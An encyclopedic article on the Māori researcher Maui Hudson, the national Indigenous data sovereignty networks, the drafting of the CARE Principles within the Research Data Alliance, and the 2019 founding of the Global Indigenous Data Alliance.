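# Maui Hudson and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance

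## Hudson and the national networks that came before the alliance

Maui Hudson is a Māori researcher at the University of Waikato in New Zealand who works on research ethics and the control of data about Indigenous Peoples. His tribal affiliations are Whakatōhea, Ngāruahine and Te Māhurehure. He trained in physiotherapy and ethics before moving into research, as he writes in the World Economic Forum's *Maui Hudson*. His published biographies give him different titles. The University of Waikato's staff profile, *Maui Hudson*, is headed Professor and Director of Te Kotahi Research Institute, but the text below describes him as co-director. Local Contexts, an organisation that attaches Indigenous communities' own labels to data, still lists him as an associate professor. The university employs him, so its heading is probably more reliable.

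Hudson helped found Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, in 2015. Similar networks formed in the United States and Australia soon afterwards. Members of the three networks had been meeting for several years when the networks agreed to create the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) at a 2019 workshop in Oñati, Spain.

### Data, sovereignty and governance

Indigenous data are information about Indigenous persons, Indigenous Peoples as collectives, or their lands, waters and resources, whoever holds it. A hospital record, a tribal genealogy and a survey of water quality can all qualify. Some participants at a 2016 meeting in Auckland preferred to reserve the term for data that Indigenous people themselves collect, manage and share, according to Te Mana Raraunga's *Summary Report of the Indigenous Data Sovereignty Summit* (2016). That definition would exclude most government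 records, the data the networks have argued about most.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous Peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them, their territories and their ways of life. The phrase adapts a term from cloud computing. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, a 2020 interview with the organisation IT for Change, Hudson explains that "data sovereignty" ordinarily means that data fall under the laws of the nation where they are stored. In the Indigenous version, data fall under the laws of the nation from which they were collected, and a tribe counts as a nation. Indigenous data governance consists of the rules and decisions that put the right into effect, both in communities and in the institutions that hold their data.

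The networks use the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, as their legal basis. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty would. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Article 31 covers the right of Indigenous Peoples to control their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and genetic resources, but does not mention data. Extending this right to data therefore requires an argument, which Kukutai and Taylor (2016) make in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, the first book on the subject from an Indigenous standpoint. They argue that a people cannot determine its own affairs while a state holds all the authority over information about it.

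Two scientific bodies also matter to Hudson's international work. The networks later wrote the CARE Principles for Indigenous data governance within the Research Data Alliance (RDA), an international body whose member groups develop infrastructure and practices for sharing research data. CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council, publishes the *Data Science Journal* and co-organises International Data Week. In *Te Mana Raraunga*, Hudson and Kukutai (2018) presented the Māori network's work at International Data Week in Gaborone, Botswana.

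### What individual privacy leaves out

Privacy law generally protects an identifiable person. It offers little protection once that person has consented or the data holder has removed all identifying information.

Individual consent and anonymity fall short in genetic research on gout in Tairāwhiti, on New Zealand's East Coast. A patient can agree to have her genome sequenced, and the laboratory can remove her name. But she shares much of that genome with her relatives, and with enough participants a researcher can publish findings about the whole tribe, such as an inherited susceptibility to disease. Any stigma from such a finding falls on people who never took part, and so does the loss if a company profits from it and returns nothing. This can happen without a breach of any participant's privacy, and no participant has the standing to consent for the rest of the tribe. In their chapter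 of Kukutai and Taylor's book, Hudson, Dickie Farrar and Lesley McLean describe one response, an agreement that Ngati Porou Hauora, a tribal health provider, developed with the biochemist Tony Merriman of the University of Otago on the use, storage and protection of the sequence data. The agreement rests on the view that a genome is a blueprint for one person and also represents the collective, so both have rights in it.

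In the 2020 interview, Hudson extends the argument beyond genetics. He criticises individual consent and individual ownership, which he calls "anathema to indigenous sensibilities", but names no privacy statute. He argues that when people consent one at a time and the prevailing ethic favours open data, large technology companies end up in control. They don't need to claim ownership, because they hold the data and can grant or refuse access. He first wants transparency about which data are Indigenous and where they are. He says communities should then be able to obtain data to run their own affairs, and take part in decisions when others use data about them.

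Hudson says this outcome follows "inevitably", which seems too strong. A regulator could limit what companies do with pooled data without recognising any collective right, although it would still be acting for individuals and would not address the gout case. A harder problem is who speaks for the collective. Hudson concedes a version of this problem when he discusses land, where the legal forms for shared ownership mostly vest it in a subset of the group, which creates further tensions. He gives no rule for cases where a tribe member wants to share her genome and the tribe objects.

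### Te Mana Raraunga, 2015 to 2016

The Māori network grew out of a workshop in Canberra sponsored by the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia and a research centre at the Australian National University. The workshop was probably held in July 2015, the date given in both the network's charter and Kukutai and Taylor's book, although Hudson's slides give June. Scholars, Indigenous organisations and officials from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States discussed what UNDRIP implies for official statistics. The charter describes the Māori participants only as a group of researchers and practitioners. Hudson's chapter in the book that came out of the workshop suggests, but does not prove, that he was among them.

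The timing was partly due to a New Zealand government project, the Integrated Data Infrastructure. It links anonymised records about individuals from tax, health, education, justice, migration and other systems, and officials intended it to eventually replace the census. Hudson, Farrar and McLean describe five tests for access: the researcher must be trustworthy, the project must serve the public interest, the setting must be secure, the data must limit the risk of disclosure, and the results must not disclose anything about a person. A project can pass all five without any tribe's agreement, even if its purpose is to compare tribes. Te Mana Raraunga's *Māori Data Sovereignty Network Charter* records the founders' worry that nobody had yet explained how Māori would govern the Māori data in the Infrastructure.

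Participants agreed to form the network at Hopuhopu on 19 October 2015 and approved the charter at Papakura Marae, a Māori meeting place in Auckland, on 5 April 2016. The charter has six purposes:

- to assert Māori rights and interests in data;
- to safeguard and protect data for and about Māori;
- to require quality and integrity in Māori data and their collection;
- to advocate for Māori involvement in governing data repositories;
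- to support Māori data infrastructure and security systems;
- to support sustainable Māori digital businesses and innovations.

A volunteer working group, Te Pokapū, ran the network. Sporle and Hudson's (2016) slides, *Te Mana Raraunga*, list ten members. Maui Hudson covered genetic data and, with Wikuki Kingi, Indigenous knowledge. Kingi also worked on Māori business. Tahu Kukutai was the demographer. Andrew Sporle and Rawiri Jansen dealt with health, Vanessa Clark and Warren Williams with business, Kirikowhai Mikaere and Dan Te Kanawa with information about tribes and their enrolled members, and James Hudson with the use of data in advocacy. Te Mana Raraunga's newsletter, *Update* (2016), adds Rikirangi Gage and lists David Jansen instead of Rawiri. They are very likely the same man, since Rawiri is the Māori form of David.

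No tribe had elected these experts and practitioners. The network's charter lets it provide data governance only where no mandated Māori body exists to do so. The Iwi Chairs Forum, a group of tribal (iwi) leaders, soon set up its own data group, and the network committed to supporting it.

The newsletters name a contact for each project, which gives some idea of who did what. Kukutai was the contact for the book, a 2016 symposium and a planned legal study of the Statistics and Privacy Acts, which did not go ahead. Hudson was the contact for data governance frameworks. Members assessed a data-sharing agreement for a Māori health organisation, the National Hauora Coalition, and used the charter to build an audit tool of eight questions. Its questions include whether an agreement recognises Māori rights in data, whether it permits the creation of tribe-specific datasets, and what protects the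 data from misuse. Te Mana Raraunga's *Update* (2017) reported that by early 2017 the tool was informing the Māori provisions of an existing governance framework.

### Canada, the United States and Australia

The oldest of these organisations is Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre, which has operated since 2010, with Ceal Tournier as its founding chairperson. It certifies research projects, surveys and information systems against four principles it has trademarked as OCAP: a First Nation *owns* its information collectively, *controls* how others gather and manage it, has *access* to it wherever it is held, and *possesses* it physically to safeguard the other three. The centre acts for First Nations, while Inuit and Métis, Canada's other Indigenous peoples, have separate arrangements.

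Te Mana Raraunga wrote OCAP into its charter as one expression of *rangatiratanga*, or self-determination. Hudson then adjusted it in a November 2016 talk, *Māori Data Sovereignty in an Open Data Environment*, where he marked data from Māori organisations "OCAP" but data about Māori and Māori resources "oCA" (Hudson, 2016). The lower-case "o" presumably stands for a weaker claim to ownership, and the "P" for possession is gone. In a chapter, Hudson, Farrar and McLean similarly suggest that only culturally sensitive data might be fully sovereign and that tribes could share authority over the rest. This position is more modest than the word "sovereignty" suggests, and easier for a statistics office to accept.

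The United States Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network (USIDSN) launched in 2016. Its co-founders, Stephanie Carroll Rainie and Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear, worked at the University of Arizona's Native Nations Institute. The network supports Indigenous data sovereignty through research, policy advocacy and education. At first it concentrated on four matters: how data can support tribal sovereignty, who collects and can obtain them, how to store them securely, and how to treat them as intellectual property.

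The founding date of Maiam nayri Wingara, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander collective in Australia, is less certain. GIDA's *History of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* gives early 2017, while a timeline in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Rainie, Walter and colleagues, 2018) gives 2016. The collective set out to develop data sovereignty principles for Australia and to identify the datasets of most strategic value to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Australia's Indigenous peoples had no treaties with the state, and Kukutai and Taylor thought that settling which bodies should hold authority over data would take more political work there than in the other countries.

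### Meetings before the alliance

The first joint meeting to consider an international network took place in Honolulu in May 2016, around the conference of the Native American and Indigenous Studies Association (NAISA). Hudson sat on a panel there with Kukutai, Sporle, Rainie, Rodriguez-Lonebear and two researchers from the Centre for Sami Research at Umeå University in Sweden. The Māori working group also organised a separate meeting at the University of Hawaiʻi, where, according to Te Mana Raraunga, researchers and practitioners from New Zealand, Hawaiʻi, the mainland United States and Australia unanimously backed an international network. It began as an email list, which the American network managed.

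The next gathering was the Indigenous Open Data Summit, which the Native Nations Institute and USIDSN hosted in Madrid on 5 October 2016, the day before the International Open Data Conference. Maui Hudson does not appear in the institute's published account, *Making research relevant* (2016). Sixteen presenters spoke, and the summit produced a consensus statement on including Indigenous peoples in the International Open Data Charter. The Māori speakers on the main conference's panel were Kukutai, Mikaere, Sporle and James Hudson, who is a different person from Maui Hudson. Maui Hudson and Kukutai later counted Madrid among their network's international advocacy, but that does not show that he attended.

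He was a facilitator at the Auckland summit on 14 November 2016, which drew more than 100 people. Tournier gave the international keynote there, and the Australian researchers Maggie Walter and Ray Lovett spoke on panels. It is less certain that Hudson took part in a masterclass in Brisbane the following March. The Australian Indigenous Governance Institute's *Indigenous data sovereignty and governance*, an advance notice apparently for that event, lists him as a presenter, but the Māori network's newsletter afterwards mentions only Kukutai.

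Randall Akee, a public policy scholar, hosted a working meeting on the governance of Indigenous data at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on 18 and 19 May 2017. The network had announced that Kukutai would give the international keynote and that Hudson would attend, and the slides in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Kukutai and Hudson, 2017) carry both names. Hudson very likely attended, although the announcement and slides date from before or during the meeting.

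A month later Hudson addressed the National Congress of American Indians (NCAI), which represents tribal governments. NCAI's *MY 2017 Draft Agenda* (2017) lists him three times at its June conference in Connecticut: in a session on Māori data sovereignty with Kukutai, on a panel before the general assembly on 14 June, and as a respondent that afternoon. The agenda shows only what was planned, but the slides for his assembly talk also survive. *Te Ahi Kā Roa* identifies him as a council member of Whakatōhea, a tribe of 13,500 that was then negotiating a settlement with the New Zealand government for the confiscation of its land. He presented access to data as part of that negotiation, because the tribe would need data for its development after the settlement. Leaders of American tribal governments were to respond to the talk.

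A later resolution, NCAI's *Support of US Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, also backed a role for tribes in drawing up principles for governing their data; USIDSN dates it to 2018. Hudson's talk may have helped bring it about, but Rainie and Rodriguez-Lonebear probably had more influence, since they spoke at the same conference and Rodriguez-Lonebear had run NCAI's survey of tribal data.

By the NAISA conference in Los Angeles on 18 May 2018, the networks were presenting together. The panel's slides list Hudson as a co-author with Rainie, Walter, Per Axelsson of Umeå, Jennifer Walker of Canada and Oscar Figueroa-Rodríguez of Mexico. The speakers' situations differed widely. Axelsson reported that Swedish law had barred the collection of data on ethnic affiliation since the 1970s, so the Sámi lacked statistics to govern. Figueroa-Rodríguez reported that nobody in Mexico was yet discussing Indigenous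 data sovereignty under that name. The American definition of the term, however, took much of its language on rights from Te Mana Raraunga's charter, according to an accompanying note. Rainie and colleagues also explained that the next task for the interest group the networks had formed within the RDA in 2017 was to draft principles of Indigenous data governance that Indigenous people would lead and define, and that outside institutions could also use.

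## Writing the CARE Principles inside the Research Data Alliance

The CARE Principles are guidance from 2019 for people and institutions that hold or use Indigenous data. The name stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The RDA was in one respect an unlikely place to write them, because it promotes data sharing. The networks had formed partly because governments and researchers were sharing data about Indigenous Peoples without their agreement.

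### From Denver to the interest group

The connection began when Stephanie Russo Carroll, the co-founder of the American network, who had earlier published under the name Rainie, convened an invited workshop on Indigenous data sovereignty at the RDA's plenary meeting in Denver in September 2016. Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear won an RDA fellowship the following year. The founders of the national networks then created the International Indigenous Data Sovereignty Interest Group, as Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez (2019) recount in *Indigenous Data Governance*. They do not mention Hudson in their account of the Denver workshop.

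An RDA interest group is a forum that can set up working groups to produce something specific. The founders wrote in the group's 2017 charter that cooperation between the networks was informal and short of resources. They planned one working group to write an international framework for Indigenous data governance and another to prepare a joint funding proposal, both running until March 2018. Members did not have to be Indigenous. The founders also told the RDA that their aims were "clearly aligned" with its own, since they too wanted more data-driven research. They did share that aim, but their statement did not address who decides when data should be shared.

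The group's co-chairs are Carroll, Hudson, Maggie Walter of Australia and Per Axelsson of Sweden, and the Research Data Alliance still listed all four in August 2026. The charter gives the chairs' disciplines as demography, history, public health and sociology. Demography fits Tahu Kukutai better than Hudson, so she may have been New Zealand's original candidate, but this is a guess. Carroll was the contact person for the group's plenary sessions.

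### The Gaborone workshop

International Data Week 2018 brought more than 850 people to Gaborone, Botswana, from 5 to 8 November. *IG International Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, the interest group's programme from the Research Data Alliance, lists three events on Indigenous data that week. The first was a pair of panels on 6 November. The group held its own session the next day, with talks on rural Mexico and on Indigenous Peoples in Botswana and the rest of Africa. Hudson had two five-minute slots, on the group's resources and on Te Mana Raraunga, and Carroll reported on the principles.

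Carroll and Hudson organised and co-led the drafting workshop on 8 November. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* credits them and eleven other participants, from institutions in eight countries. All but two of the thirteen worked at universities or similar institutions. Walter commented on the draft later, and Axelsson is not listed as a participant or a commenter.

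Before the meeting, the organisers compared the principles in nine documents. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020) list them in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. Six came from Indigenous organisations:

- Te Mana Raraunga's principles of Māori data sovereignty;
- a 2018 communiqué from Maiam nayri Wingara;
- the American network's principles of Indigenous data governance;
- Canada's OCAP principles;
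- a set of principles for ethical research with Métis people;
- the National Inuit Strategy on Research.

The other three were the Open Data Charter's principles for governments, a list of properties for data traded as a commodity (STREAM), and the FAIR Principles. FAIR is guidance from 2016 that scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The American principles did not appear in final form until 2020, so the organisers presumably worked from a draft. One draft survives in the US Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Summary*. It begins with inherent sovereignty, and the network meant it to contribute to international principles that bodies such as the RDA would adopt.

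Participants sorted the principles by whether they concerned data, people or purpose. For example, a principle about file formats concerns data, and one about who benefits concerns people and purpose. Indigenous and mainstream documents both contained principles about data, but the Indigenous ones put more weight on people and purpose. The participants thought the mainstream documents already covered data well enough, so they limited the new text to people and purpose.

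This decision kept CARE short and let institutions adopt it without giving up FAIR, but it left a gap on data quality. The Māori network's charter requires quality in Māori data, while CARE has no principle on accuracy and FAIR mainly concerns how people describe and store data. A statistics office could therefore make a census fully FAIR without correcting an undercount. The 2010 United States census missed 4.9% of American Indians and Alaska Natives, the highest undercount of any group, according to Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez.

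After agreeing on the four headings, the participants split into small groups to draft each principle and its sub-principles. The organisers then circulated the draft to members of the networks, Indigenous leaders, scholars and allies, electronically and through presentations. Comments came from fifteen named people, including Kukutai, Walter and Andrew Sporle, and from the Alaska Native Policy Center and the Oñati workshop that agreed to create GIDA. Carroll and colleagues do not describe what the comments changed. GIDA released the principles in September 2019.

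According to the contribution statement in the 2020 paper, Carroll coordinated the drafting and was the paper's main author. Hudson, listed last as senior author, was "significantly involved" in drafting both the principles and the paper. He was therefore one of CARE's principal authors, but Carroll probably did more of the work.

### What CARE requires

The wording below condenses the explanation in the 2020 paper and the version in the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*.

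- **Collective benefit:** Institutions must design data systems so that Indigenous Peoples benefit from them. Communities should be able to reuse the data, base policy on them, evaluate services with them and create data that reflect their own values.
- **Authority to control:** Institutions must recognise Indigenous Peoples' rights in their data. Indigenous Peoples set the rules for governing the data and decide how the data represent them and their lands. They also need access to data that help them govern.
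- **Responsibility:** People who work with the data must build respectful relationships with the communities concerned, and help them to develop data skills and to use their own languages. They must also publish evidence of how their work supports self-determination and who benefits.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous Peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, from collection to reuse. Indigenous Peoples themselves judge the harms, benefits and possible future uses.

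Carroll and colleagues expect data governance to address all four CARE principles, but their authority principle is less absolute than its name suggests. Other institutions hold most Indigenous data, and for those data they ask only that Indigenous Peoples be "actively involved in stewardship decisions". On one reading, a museum could consult a tribe, overrule it and still say that it had involved the tribe. The wording also supports a stricter reading, in which Indigenous Peoples have what amounts to a veto because they set the governance rules under CARE.

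### What FAIR leaves out

A researcher can usually check whether a dataset is FAIR by looking at its description, format and terms of access, without speaking to the people the data describe. The genetic data on gout in Tairāwhiti could satisfy FAIR whether or not any tribe had agreed to the research. Carroll, Herczog, Hudson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* that FAIR ignores relationships, differences in power and the conditions under which the data were collected.

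The criticism applies more strongly to open data than to FAIR. As the same paper points out, a closed dataset can be FAIR, because FAIR does not require free access for everyone. An archive could keep tribal records behind a permission system and still meet every FAIR criterion. But FAIR doesn't settle who should grant permission, a question that CARE at least addresses.

Records can also be findable for one group of users and not for another. Rose Barrowcliffe of Maiam nayri Wingara described an example for *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice*, a 2025 SciDataCon session. The New York Botanical Garden holds more than 20,000 plant specimens collected in Australia since colonisation began. The records name the species and the collector but not the Aboriginal nation whose land each plant came from, so a nation cannot search for its own plants the way a botanist can search for a species.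 Barrowcliffe's project tests ways of using location data to propose which nation each record belongs to.

Conversely, tribal databases built on systems such as Mukurtu, which applies a community's own access rules, follow CARE but often lack the descriptive metadata that FAIR calls for. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend making Indigenous data FAIR as well. They also want datasets that mix Indigenous and other data to include machine-readable provenance (the data's origin and history) and to show whom users must ask for consent. The later IEEE standard covers the provenance part of that proposal.

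### CARE and the Māori principles

In their slides from the same week in Gaborone, Hudson and Kukutai set out six principles of Māori data sovereignty: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Two reappear in CARE almost by name, as collective benefit and authority to control. CARE's responsibility principle covers much of relationships and obligations. CARE's fourth principle, ethics, is not a heading in the Māori list, and CARE has no separate principle for reciprocity or guardianship.

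Despite this overlap, CARE did not come only from Māori work. "Control" is also the C in OCAP, which the 2020 paper lists first among the earlier work the networks drew on. CARE leaves out OCAP's ownership and possession. Hudson had weakened or dropped the same two elements in his 2016 talk when discussing data about Māori that others held. He may have argued for the omission at Gaborone, but there was good reason to avoid those words anyway, because CARE was meant for repositories that would not hand over their collections.

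The Māori tools were also more specific than CARE. To pass the network's audit tool, a data-sharing agreement must recognise relationships under the Treaty, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. CARE could not require this because it is an international text, and some Indigenous peoples, such as those in Australia, had no treaties with the state when the networks wrote it. It relies on UNDRIP instead. The slides also contain ten questions for anyone who wants to reuse existing data, such as how sensitive the data are and whether the new use is in the spirit of the original one. Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez explain how the answers can guide decisions. Highly sensitive data call for Māori control or partnership, moderately sensitive data may need only consultation or notice, and Māori may choose to leave the rest open. CARE gives no such scale, so two institutions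 could apply it to the same dataset and reach different decisions.

### The RDA after 2019

The RDA signed a memorandum of understanding with GIDA in 2019 and became formally affiliated with it. The RDA's *Organisational & Affiliate Membership* requires an affiliate to work globally, agree specific points of collaboration and give the RDA an equivalent role in its own organisation. Carroll and colleagues present the affiliation as a way to promote CARE throughout the RDA, but the terms do not oblige the RDA's members to follow CARE.

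The interest group later presented CARE and GIDA to RDA members at a plenary session, *Advancing Indigenous Data Sovereignty*. In June 2020, Hudson was one of nine contributors to the *GIDA-RDA COVID-19 Guidelines for Data Sharing Respecting Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, part of the RDA's wider advice on sharing data during the pandemic.

The 2020 paper also names the Smithsonian Institution and the Open Data Charter as early adopters, but of the three, only the RDA had made a formal commitment. The Smithsonian had issued a directive that identified culturally sensitive material as a category needing more care, which the paper describes as an "opportunity" to bring in CARE. A working group of the Open Data Charter had held a discussion. In the paper's own comparison, the Charter's principles directly addressed only one of the four parts of CARE, collective benefit.

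Measuring compliance with CARE has taken longer than Carroll and colleagues hoped. The RDA's FAIR Data Maturity Model group had found thirteen competing ways to assess whether data were FAIR, and spent eighteen months agreeing on common criteria. After CARE's release, the interest group and the FAIR group held two joint online sessions, which led to the 2021 paper. In it, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody yet had a process for assessing whether a research project met CARE. They thought a similar eighteen-month effort could produce one by 2022 if everything went efficiently.

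In October 2025 the team building the CARE Data Maturity Model was still seeking comments on its criteria and on how to turn them into a web tool, according to SciDataCon. The delay is probably due in part to the need to ask a people whether a project respects their authority, whereas a researcher can assess a file's format alone. The presenters reported that CARE had informed UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science and the research ethics code of the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies. Another abstract for the same session called CARE "underutilised". Both can be true, since an organisation can cite a principle in its policy long before its staff change how they handle data.

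### CODATA's part

The 2020 paper, the first formal publication of CARE, appeared in CODATA's *Data Science Journal*. Mark Parsons, the journal's editor-in-chief, was a co-author and had taken part in the Gaborone workshop, but had no role in reviewing the paper. CODATA also has a role in International Data Week, which combines an RDA plenary with SciDataCon, the scientific conference that CODATA organises with the World Data System, another body of the International Science Council.

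Neither role is a formal tie between CODATA and GIDA, and there appears to be none. In July 2026, CODATA's *Partner Organisations* listed the bodies with which CODATA has a memorandum of understanding. They included the RDA and the GO FAIR Foundation, which promotes FAIR, but not GIDA. GIDA's link with CODATA therefore runs through the RDA and individual researchers.

CODATA supports CARE as policy. In its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027, CODATA (2023) commits to helping put CARE into practice, along with UNESCO's open science principles and two other sets of principles. It also holds that research data should be "as open as possible and as restricted as necessary". CODATA does not explain in the plan who decides what is necessary, which is the question CARE was meant to raise. In *Reimagining Data Futures* (2025), Gitanjali Yadav, who co-chairs CODATA's data policy committee, describes its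 work on applying CARE alongside FAIR as ongoing.

### Langton's objection and the 2025 communiqué

International Data Week 2025 met in Brisbane from 13 to 16 October, with 807 delegates from 75 countries, according to its host, the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC). The opening plenary was titled "CAREful Indigenous Data Governance", and Marcia Langton, an Aboriginal Australian anthropologist, gave the last of its three talks. In *When CARE Meets Reality*, Yadav (2025) paraphrases her as arguing that Indigenous data governance is a political project that begins with who holds power, and that no FAIR or CARE principle can substitute for Indigenous control.

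At the same plenary, for example, Alfred J. P. Lin described two decades of data work with Taiwan's Indigenous Peoples. Yadav asked him whether the resulting knowledge belonged to his institute, the government or the peoples themselves. By her account, he gave no clear answer, even though the session was about CARE.

Langton seems to object to principles that lack legal and political power, rather than to principles as such. Langton, McLellan and colleagues (2026) later wrote the *Framework for the Governance of Indigenous Data* for part of the Australian Research Data Commons. It uses CARE and FAIR together, but also calls for changes to Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, which limits Indigenous participation in national data sharing.

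GIDA had addressed part of this problem a few months earlier in its communiqué *CARE Directs Us Home* (Taitingfong, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which the Native Nations Institute posted on 31 July 2025. *CARE Directs Us Home* calls CARE a "minimum standard for all Indigenous data", including data collected in the past. Where a people has its own rules, those take priority, so a data holder answers to specific rights-holders rather than to a general text. Communities without such rules can use CARE as a starting point. Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC) shared the communiqué as a call for institutions and standards bodies to respect community standards.

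Hudson is not among the fifteen listed authors, although Carroll and Kukutai are. The organisers also don't list him as a speaker or author for SciDataCon's Brisbane session on a decade of Māori data sovereignty, *The transformative impact of the CARE Principles and Māori Data Sovereignty*. His absence doesn't show that he disagreed with either, but he is not credited with GIDA's clarification of a text he helped write.

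One version of Langton's objection is that an institution might adopt CARE and then ignore the rules of the people concerned. GIDA's communiqué now plainly rules that out. It is less clear what "local" means. GIDA lists the Karuk Tribe's research policy, which a tribal government can back, beside the principles of Te Mana Raraunga, a national network whose members no tribe elected. The communiqué does not specify which should prevail if a tribe and a national network disagree.

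An institution that holds the data also still decides whether to follow local rules, and faces no penalty under the communiqué if it refuses. Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez give two American examples of stronger control. The Navajo Nation's research board approves studies on Navajo land and requires researchers to hand over all their data when they finish. A 1990 federal law requires institutions that receive federal money to return human remains and sacred objects, with prison and fines as penalties. Institutions had returned nearly 60,000 sets of remains by the time of their paper, but the law had taken almost twenty years to pass. CARE was much quicker to write and spread more easily, partly because it gave nobody that kind of control.

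## The founding of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance and its later statements

GIDA began at a workshop on 11 and 12 July 2019 in Oñati, a town in Spain's Basque Country. Maggie Walter and Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear convened it to examine how UNDRIP could be used to support Indigenous rights in data. The networks already had a draft of CARE but no joint organisation to publish and promote it.

Hudson was one of eighteen participants. He and Carroll also hosted a preparatory meeting on an international research strategy, which a University of Arizona programme paid for, according to the Native Nations Institute's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Workshop in Onati, Spain* (2019). The published accounts don't credit any one person with the idea of an alliance. In Honolulu three years earlier, researchers from several of the same countries had already backed an international network.

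### Who took part

The Māori version of the workshop's communiqué, *Pānui Ōkawa Mana Raraunga Iwi Taketake Oñati (ID-SOV)*, lists all eighteen people. Five worked in New Zealand (Hudson, Tahu Kukutai, Andrew Sporle, Donna Cormack and Kiri West), five in the United States and three in Australia, the three countries with established networks. Per Axelsson came from Sweden and Oscar Figueroa-Rodríguez from Mexico, where the organisers described networks as emerging. That description was probably generous for Mexico, because Figueroa-Rodríguez had reported only a year earlier that nobody there was discussing the subject under that name.

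The other three were Gustavo Rojas of the Universidad Libre in Colombia, Joxerramon Bengoetxea of the University of the Basque Country, and Elizabeth Coombs, who chaired a taskforce for the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy. The organisers counted the Basque region as a country in their total of seven.

Nobody came from a Canadian institution. This was a large gap, since Canada's First Nations had the oldest data governance organisation and the OCAP principles that the other networks had borrowed from. The omission was probably not deliberate, because the conveners had praised OCAP in their workshop plans and counted Canada among the countries with active networks. The list also includes no tribal government. Sixteen of the eighteen worked at universities or colleges, and the closest to a tribal body was the epidemiology centre in New Mexico that employed Michele Suina.

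### The workshop's three conclusions

The participants concluded that UNDRIP is a necessary but insufficient foundation for Indigenous rights in data. Walter and Rodriguez-Lonebear had set out much of the reasoning beforehand, in the International Institute for the Sociology of Law's *International Law, the United Nations Declarations of the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*. UNDRIP is necessary because it gives Indigenous Peoples the right to decide their own development, and they can't do that without information about their citizens, territories and resources. The communiqué cites thirteen UNDRIP articles in support. But UNDRIP does not bind states, and few official statistics agencies had made meaningful concessions to Indigenous rights in data. Scholars had also written little about which laws could put those rights into effect. The participants therefore called for Indigenous Peoples to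 design their own legal and regulatory approaches. They did not explain how such rules would bind a government or company that rejected them.

They also concluded that national networks are best placed to act for their own peoples, but need a global alliance to advance a shared vision. Law and politics differ too much between countries for one body to run everything. For example, a Māori network can invoke the Treaty with the Crown, an option that Australia's network lacked. But no single national network can speak for all the others to international organisations. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Kukutai, Carroll and Walter, 2020), a chapter in an annual survey of Indigenous affairs, describes GIDA as a "network of networks" that would build relationships with global bodies and share methods between countries. CARE's appearance by 2023 in a draft decision on genetic sequence data under the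 Convention on Biological Diversity is some evidence that this worked, because a national network would have had little standing in those treaty negotiations.

Finally, the participants concluded that laws on personal privacy do not meet collective needs, and that there was an urgent need for collective Indigenous privacy laws, regulations and standards. The dispute over New Zealand's 2018 census is the kind they had in mind. Fewer than 70% of Māori returned individual forms, and the statistics office, Stats NZ, tried to fill the gaps with records from other government agencies. Te Mana Raraunga asked whether Stats NZ had social and cultural licence to do this without free, prior and informed consent. An independent panel on data quality raised similar questions. The complaint was about who had given permission, which a law against disclosing people's details does not address.

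Kukutai, Carroll and Walter also give the Australian example of a government discussion paper on new data-sharing legislation, which did not mention Indigenous data until Maiam nayri Wingara made submissions. Omissions like this are easy to make when the law recognises only individuals. The European Union's main privacy law still has this limit. *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations* (Siri, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as robust for individuals but finds that it offers limited safeguards for collective rights.

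The participants agreed to form GIDA, endorsed CARE, and supported the passages on Indigenous data sovereignty in the Special Rapporteur's recommendation on health data. Coombs's presence may explain why they singled out that recommendation, which does not bind states. GIDA and its website launched on 13 September 2019, the same day as CARE. According to GIDA's account of the workshop, its name is also the Basque word for "guide".

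### How GIDA works and who belongs to it

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) describes itself as a network of Indigenous researchers, data practitioners and policy activists. Its stated aim is to advance Indigenous control of Indigenous data. Its objectives are to advance data sovereignty and governance, assert Indigenous Peoples' rights and interests in data, advocate for data that serve their self-determined wellbeing, and reinforce their right to make decisions according to their own values and collective interests. GIDA also welcomes community groups, technology providers, policymakers, planners and businesses that share its aim, though it is unclear from the wording whether all of these must be Indigenous.

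There appears to be no public account of how GIDA makes decisions, chooses its chair or pays for its work. Carroll was its chair in 2023, according to the Udall Center's *‘12 Indigenous Peoples’ Rights in Data’ Defined by Global Indigenous Data Alliance* (2023). She was also associate director of the Udall Center, which is part of the University of Arizona, and led the Collaboratory for Indigenous Data Governance, a research group that has done much of the drafting for GIDA. The alliance therefore probably relies heavily on the time of university staff, particularly those at Arizona.

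GIDA's members have taken different views of government involvement. Maiam nayri Wingara decided early on to refuse government funding so it could criticise freely, as Walter recalls in the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2026). The Pacific Data Sovereignty Network, which formed in Auckland on 29 November 2019, gives officials from Stats NZ and the Ministry for Pacific Peoples seats on its committee. It represents Pacific peoples living in New Zealand, so GIDA's growth in the Pacific has partly been in a country that already had a network.

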